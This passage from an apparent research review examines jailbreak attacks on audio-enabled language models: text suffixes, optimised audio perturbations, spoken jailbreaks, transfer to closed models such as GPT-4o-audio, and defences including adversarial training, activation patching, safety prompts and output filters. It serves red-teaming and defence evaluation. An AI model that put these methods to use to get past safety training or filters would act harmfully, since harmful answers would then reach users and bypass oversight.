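Screening reduces the part of the search that takes the most compute, but GPT-2 can't process sound. Its ranking of the suffixes might match the target model's ranking less closely when the target also receives audio. The target model would then have to score more candidates, and screening would save less compute.

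A fair comparison would also have to give GCG alone the same faster text search.

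## Do these attacks reach deployed models, and what defends against them?

A product built on an open-weight model is exposed to every attack described so far, because attackers can download the same weights. The risk to a closed model is harder to judge. Without its gradients, an attacker has to optimise a perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers, or use a method that needs no gradients. Some providers may convert speech to text before the language model receives it, in which case an audio perturbation works only if it changes the transcript. If the product listens through a microphone, the perturbation also has to work after being played through a loudspeaker across a room.

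In most published tests, gradient-based attacks transfer poorly between models, whereas jailbreaks written in ordinary language and read aloud have worked well on closed models. Several defences lower attack success rates, but most of the tests used attacks that were not designed to get around the defence.

### Transfer to other models

Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on one open model and tested them on another, Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests within ten attempts. The paper is inconsistent about the source model, which is Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results, including the table and the plot, but Tulu3-8B-DPO in the description of the set-up.

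The smaller model is more likely to be the source, which affects how to interpret the 15%. GCG often succeeded on Qwen2.5-0.5B within a step or two, so many suffixes may have had almost no optimisation before the search stopped. A longer search might produce suffixes that transfer better, or it might make them worse by exploiting peculiarities of the small model, as Ren and colleagues found with images. The main results also omit Qwen3-8B's success rate without a suffix, so the model might have answered some of those requests anyway.

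Even weak transfer can be worthwhile for an attacker, because a search step on a 0.5-billion-parameter model takes about a sixteenth as much computation as one on an 8-billion-parameter model.

For audio, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SoundBreak*, attacked models that take sound, video and text together. They changed only the sound and counted an attack as a success if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so these are not jailbreaks. The January preprint by Hussain and colleagues gives success rates for perturbations that lower the probability of the correct answer:

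| Perturbation made on | Tested on VideoLLaMA2 | Tested on Qwen2.5-Omni | Tested on Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.3% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.0% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Transfer is low in absolute terms, but these perturbations were weak even on the models they were computed on. Qwen2.5-Omni gave wrong answers almost as often with the perturbation computed on VideoLLaMA2 (4.6%) as with its own (5.1%). The table therefore provides little evidence about how a strong perturbation would transfer.

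The team did have much stronger perturbations. One that pushed the audio encoder's output away from its normal value succeeded 89% of the time on VideoLLaMA2, and one that combined all six objectives succeeded 96% of the time. For the encoder attack, the preprint reports the similarity between each encoder's normal and perturbed outputs, where 1 means no change in direction. The similarity fell to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's own encoder but stayed at 0.62 or above on the others. This suggests the attack is partly specific to one encoder, though it doesn't show how many answers would change on another model.

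The combined perturbation didn't carry over well to new kinds of sound either. On the same model, it succeeded on only 13.8% of questions about musical performances.

### Through a loudspeaker and a room

A microphone in a room picks up a sound together with its echoes. Suppose the perturbation is (0.005, −0.003, −0.002), as in the earlier PGD example, and the room adds one echo at half strength, one sample later. The microphone then receives (0.005, −0.0005, −0.0035), followed by a last echo of −0.001. The echo almost cancels the second change and makes the third 75% larger. Real rooms add thousands of echoes, and the loudspeaker and microphone also change the sound.

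Researchers can simulate a room by applying its impulse response, a record of the echoes that follow a single click. Hussain and colleagues report that their perturbations stayed effective under this simulation, but the perturbations were loud. In the preprint, the encoder attack had a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.8 decibels, so the perturbation had about 1.5 times the energy of the original sound. Fang and colleagues' perturbations were more than 20 decibels quieter than the speech, and a room could affect them quite differently.

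In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) ran more than 8 million tests of speech recognisers in simulated room acoustics. Including the acoustics raised word error rates by up to 94.5% in relative terms, so tests that ignore the room can underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it. They also distinguish how noticeable an attack is at its source from how well it works at the victim's microphone. A single signal-to-noise ratio calculated from the audio file can't describe both.

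In *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) made perturbations that caused audio language models such as Qwen2-Audio to respond to a wake word or carry out a harmful command. They also used background noise to worsen the models' answers. They report that such noise can affect other people's conversations when someone plays it through the air.

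There appears to be no published test of JAMA or SAMA on a model other than the one used for the search, or through a loudspeaker. Krishnan and colleagues limit the audio perturbation to 60 decibels below full volume. If someone played JAMA's sound at the volume of speech, the perturbation would be about 29 decibels quieter than the background noise in a quiet room, by Carlini and Wagner's comparison, and the noise would probably drown it out. The base sound would still be audible, but the attack would lose most of what PGD had added.

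A joint attack also needs a text input for the suffix, and a voice-only assistant has none. Reading a GCG suffix aloud destroys most of its effect, as the AdvWave tests showed.

### Do attackers need gradients?

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, compared three existing text jailbreaks, typed and read aloud by a speech synthesiser, with four attacks designed for audio. None of the seven needs access to the target's weights. The team sent 100 harmful requests to four open models and to a June 2025 preview of GPT-4o-audio, a closed model. They scored each response from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied. These are the average scores, with ranges where a row covers several attacks:

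| Input | Five models | GPT-4o-audio alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, typed | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Plain request, spoken | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Text jailbreaks, typed | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Text jailbreaks, spoken | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Attacks designed for audio | 0.23 to 0.62 | 0.06 to 0.58 |

On GPT-4o-audio, every spoken text jailbreak beat every attack designed for audio. But on the open model InteractiveOmni, two of the audio attacks scored above 0.6, while the spoken text jailbreaks scored 0.21 to 0.35.

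Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how similarly a model represents speech and text. Developers train these models to give a spoken sentence nearly the same internal representation as the written one, so a jailbreak that works in writing should also work in speech. They prove a limit on how much the two can differ:

|P_audio − P_text| ≤ √(K/2)

P_audio and P_text are the probabilities of an unsafe response to the spoken and typed versions. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of representations, which is 0 if they have the same distribution. For the jailbreak that worked best in speech, the team estimated K at 0.02 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so the probabilities can differ by at most 0.10. The measured scores differed by 0.09 (0.84 typed and 0.75 spoken). On InteractiveOmni, K was above 3 for all three jailbreaks. The formula's limit is then greater than 1, which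 rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

Text jailbreaks also transferred between models. Chen and colleagues took prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni and played them to the other models. The best method averaged 0.71 over four models and reached 0.81 on GPT-4o-audio. These figures somewhat overstate transfer because the selection excluded the requests that were hardest on Qwen3-Omni. The same method scored 0.74 on GPT-4o-audio with all 100 requests included.

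The comparison doesn't include a gradient-based audio attack, but JALMBench allows a rough one. AdvWave has a version that uses gradients and another in which a language model rewrites the request and a synthesiser reads it aloud. Peng and colleagues ran both on three open models:

| Model | Plain spoken request | AdvWave with gradients | AdvWave without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 88.2% | 100.0% |
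| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 82.9% | 96.7% |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 72.4% | 83.3% |

The version without gradients did better on all three and also reached 91.1% on GPT-4o-Audio. But it had an advantage because it could rewrite each request up to 30 times, using feedback from the same model that judged success.

Gradient search is therefore unlikely to be the easiest method for someone who only wants a closed model to answer a harmful request. It matters more for attacks that have to go unnoticed, because an optimised perturbation could be hidden in a recording that somebody else plays to their assistant, whereas anyone in the room can hear a spoken jailbreak.

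### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, already standard for image classifiers, attacks a model during training and teaches it to respond safely anyway. Alexos, Peri and colleagues, in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, presented in August 2025, applied it to models that answer spoken questions in text. Each adversarial training step has two parts:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and use PGD to find a perturbation that makes an agreeing answer to a harmful question more likely.
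2. Keep the perturbation fixed and adjust the weights to make a refusal more likely.

The team alternated between a pass through 4 hours of harmful questions, trained in this way, and a pass through up to 150 hours of ordinary questions with helpful answers. They then ran a new PGD attack on each finished model, using 66 harmful questions that it had not seen. The table gives the share of responses that a language-model judge considered safe:

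| Training | 800 million parameters, attacked | 3 billion parameters, no attack | 3 billion parameters, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.5% | 59.1% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary safety training | 7.6% | 97.0% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training | 33.3% | 100.0% | 71.2% |

Ordinary safety training looked almost perfect only when no one was attacking the model. Adversarial training helped, but the attack still worked on more than a quarter of the questions. On the larger model, the attack worked on 15 fewer of the 66 questions after adversarial training than after ordinary training, a difference of 23 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points.

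The true safety rates are probably lower. In a check against human labels, the judge detected only 65% of unsafe responses. If it missed the same share here and labeled no safe responses as unsafe, about 56% of the adversarially trained model's responses would be safe, compared with about 21% after ordinary safety training.

The results depended heavily on the mix of training data. With only 25 hours of ordinary questions, the larger model's safety rate under attack was 18.2%, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training. The smaller model did best with 50 hours and got worse with 150. The share of relevant answers didn't fall (86%, compared with 83% after ordinary safety training).

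Training the larger model used 50 PGD steps for each harmful question, so each one took roughly 51 times as much computation as usual. With 6,600 harmful questions and 160,000 ordinary ones, training takes about three times as much computation overall. Running the finished model takes no more computation than before.

### Repairing activations while the model runs

A defender can also leave the weights alone and change the model's internal activations as it processes a request. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, tested this at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. They looked for neurons that react strongly to adversarial noise by measuring

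ΔA = average of |A(x + δ) − A(x)|

where A(x) is a neuron's activation for the clean recording, A(x + δ) is its activation for the altered one, and the average runs over positions in the input. They then used activation patching to give the most sensitive neurons their activations from a clean version of the sound.

Their PGD attack succeeded on 79% of spoken requests to Qwen2-Audio, while random noise never worked. The table shows how well two defences stopped the attack on this model and what they did to its ordinary performance:

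| Defence | Attacks stopped | Usefulness in conversation, out of 10 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.6% |
| Removing noise from the recording | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.4% |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | about 99% | 6.80 | 3.2% |

Patching stopped 99% of attacks when the team patched in activations from the true clean recording, which a real defender wouldn't have. The team tested usefulness with a recording cleaned by a denoiser, as a real system would have to, and found the model no less useful. The two columns therefore describe different versions of the defence, and the 99% doesn't show how well the deployable version stops attacks.

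The denoiser alone stopped 99.2% of attacks, because the team had optimised the perturbations on a model without a denoiser. The attacker in the experiment knew the model's weights but did not take the defence into account, although MBZUAI's summary for general readers, *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), presents the defence as surviving "a fully informed attacker".

Patching takes about three times as much computation per request, plus the denoising. A simpler defence from SpeechGuard, which adds white noise to every recording, harmed transcription more. Even the mildest setting that Djanibekov and colleagues tested raised the word error rate to 7.3%.

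### Instructions and filters

A company that uses someone else's model may be unable to retrain it or change its activations, but it can add instructions and check the answers. Peng and colleagues tested three sets of safety instructions, which tell the model to look for harmful content in the audio and refuse. They also tested two filters, which read the written answer and block it if it seems harmful. The success rates are averages over 12 models, for plain spoken requests and eight attacks. The last column gives accuracy on 455 harmless multiple-choice questions:

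| Defence | Type | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| AdaShield | instructions | 34.1% | 34.0% |
| FigStep | instructions | 40.5% | 38.0% |
| JailbreakBench | instructions | 43.7% | 38.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | filter | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | filter | 43.1% | 40.1% |

Llama Guard stopped almost as many attacks as the best instructions and hardly affected accuracy. But the accuracy test used quiz questions about common knowledge, which a safety filter is unlikely to block. A test with legitimate questions about medicine or security would better show how often the filter wrongly blocks answers.

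The results behind these averages differ widely between models. AdaShield cut the attack success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash from 61.7% to 20.7%, and accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. On the smaller model DiVA, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 9.7%. The instructions barely protected SpeechGPT.

Filters also increase the number of attempts an attack needs, which gives a provider more opportunities to notice it. For three attacks that make repeated attempts, Llama Guard more than doubled the average number needed on requests where the attack still succeeded.

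### Which defences cover both inputs?

The studies by Alexos et al. and Djanibekov et al. attacked only the audio. Peng et al. used spoken requests, combined with typed text in one attack, but did not compute gradients against the defences. No published study appears to test a defence against optimised text and audio together.

Cleaning the audio can't remove a typed suffix, so even a perfect audio defence would leave Qwen2 Audio exposed to GCG, which can break it with text alone. Adversarial training could include suffixes as well as sounds, but each training step would take far more compute because finding a suffix requires scoring many candidates. A filter that reads the model's answer has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on which input caused the model to comply.

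When a defense includes a filter, the model that judges the attack's success has to be different from the filter. Llama Guard 3 was the judge in the JAMA tests, so adding it to those models as a filter would block exactly the responses that counted as successes. JAMA's measured success rate would fall to zero, even though some harmful answers that Llama Guard misses would still get through. Preferably, people should also check some of the answers that pass the filter.

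### Why the attack has to know about the defence

A defence changes the loss that an attacker needs to minimise. Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations (the numbers here are invented). The first has a loss of 0.2 on the undefended model and 3.0 on the defended one, and the second has losses of 0.4 and 0.5. An attacker who ignores the defence picks the first, which then fails, so the defence looks very effective. If the attacker includes the defence in the search, they pick the second, which works almost as well as it does on the undefended model.

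Athalye and colleagues broke most of the image defences they examined. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which attacks adapted to 12 recent defences bypassed them more than 90% of the time, although the defences' original tests had reported almost no failures.

Adversarial training has had the most demanding test of the defences here, because Alexos and colleagues computed the attack's gradients on the defended model itself. But they used the same kind of attack in training and testing, so the results don't show whether the model also resists typed suffixes or jailbreaks in ordinary language.

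Djanibekov and colleagues argue that they didn't need to test transferred attacks, because a defence that stops a stronger attacker also stops weaker ones. This would be a good argument if the stronger attacker had optimised against the defence, but it had not. Even then, the argument wouldn't cover other kinds of attack, such as a persuasive spoken request, which contains no noise for the defence to remove.

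### What to test before release

Which attacks an evaluator needs to run depends on what outsiders can do with the product:

| Product | Attacks to test |
|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Gradient-based attacks on text, audio and both; jailbreaks in ordinary language |
| Closed model that accepts typed text and audio files | Typed and spoken jailbreaks; perturbations transferred from several open models, in one input and in both |
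| Voice-only assistant | Spoken jailbreaks; optimised sounds played in real rooms |

The developer of a closed model has its weights and should run gradient-based attacks on it too. Attacks built on today's open models transfer poorly to closed ones, but that offers little protection if the weights leak or someone finds a source model whose attacks transfer better.

Beyond the conditions for a fair comparison given earlier, the evidence supports several further requirements:

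- **Attack the whole system.** The search should include every instruction, filter and denoiser that the product uses, and evaluators should repeat it whenever a defence changes.
- **Try more than one joint schedule.** JAMA alone would have missed much of Gemma 3N's weakness with telephone speech, which SAMA exposed.
- **Include the right controls.** Besides the control for unoptimised sound, evaluators need two figures for transfer tests: the target's success rate with no attack and the perturbation's success rate on its source model.
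- **Measure what the defence costs.** This means computation per request, accuracy on ordinary speech and typed text, and refusals of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.
- **Report results for each type of attack.** An average can hide a complete failure against one of them, and an attacker needs only one that works.
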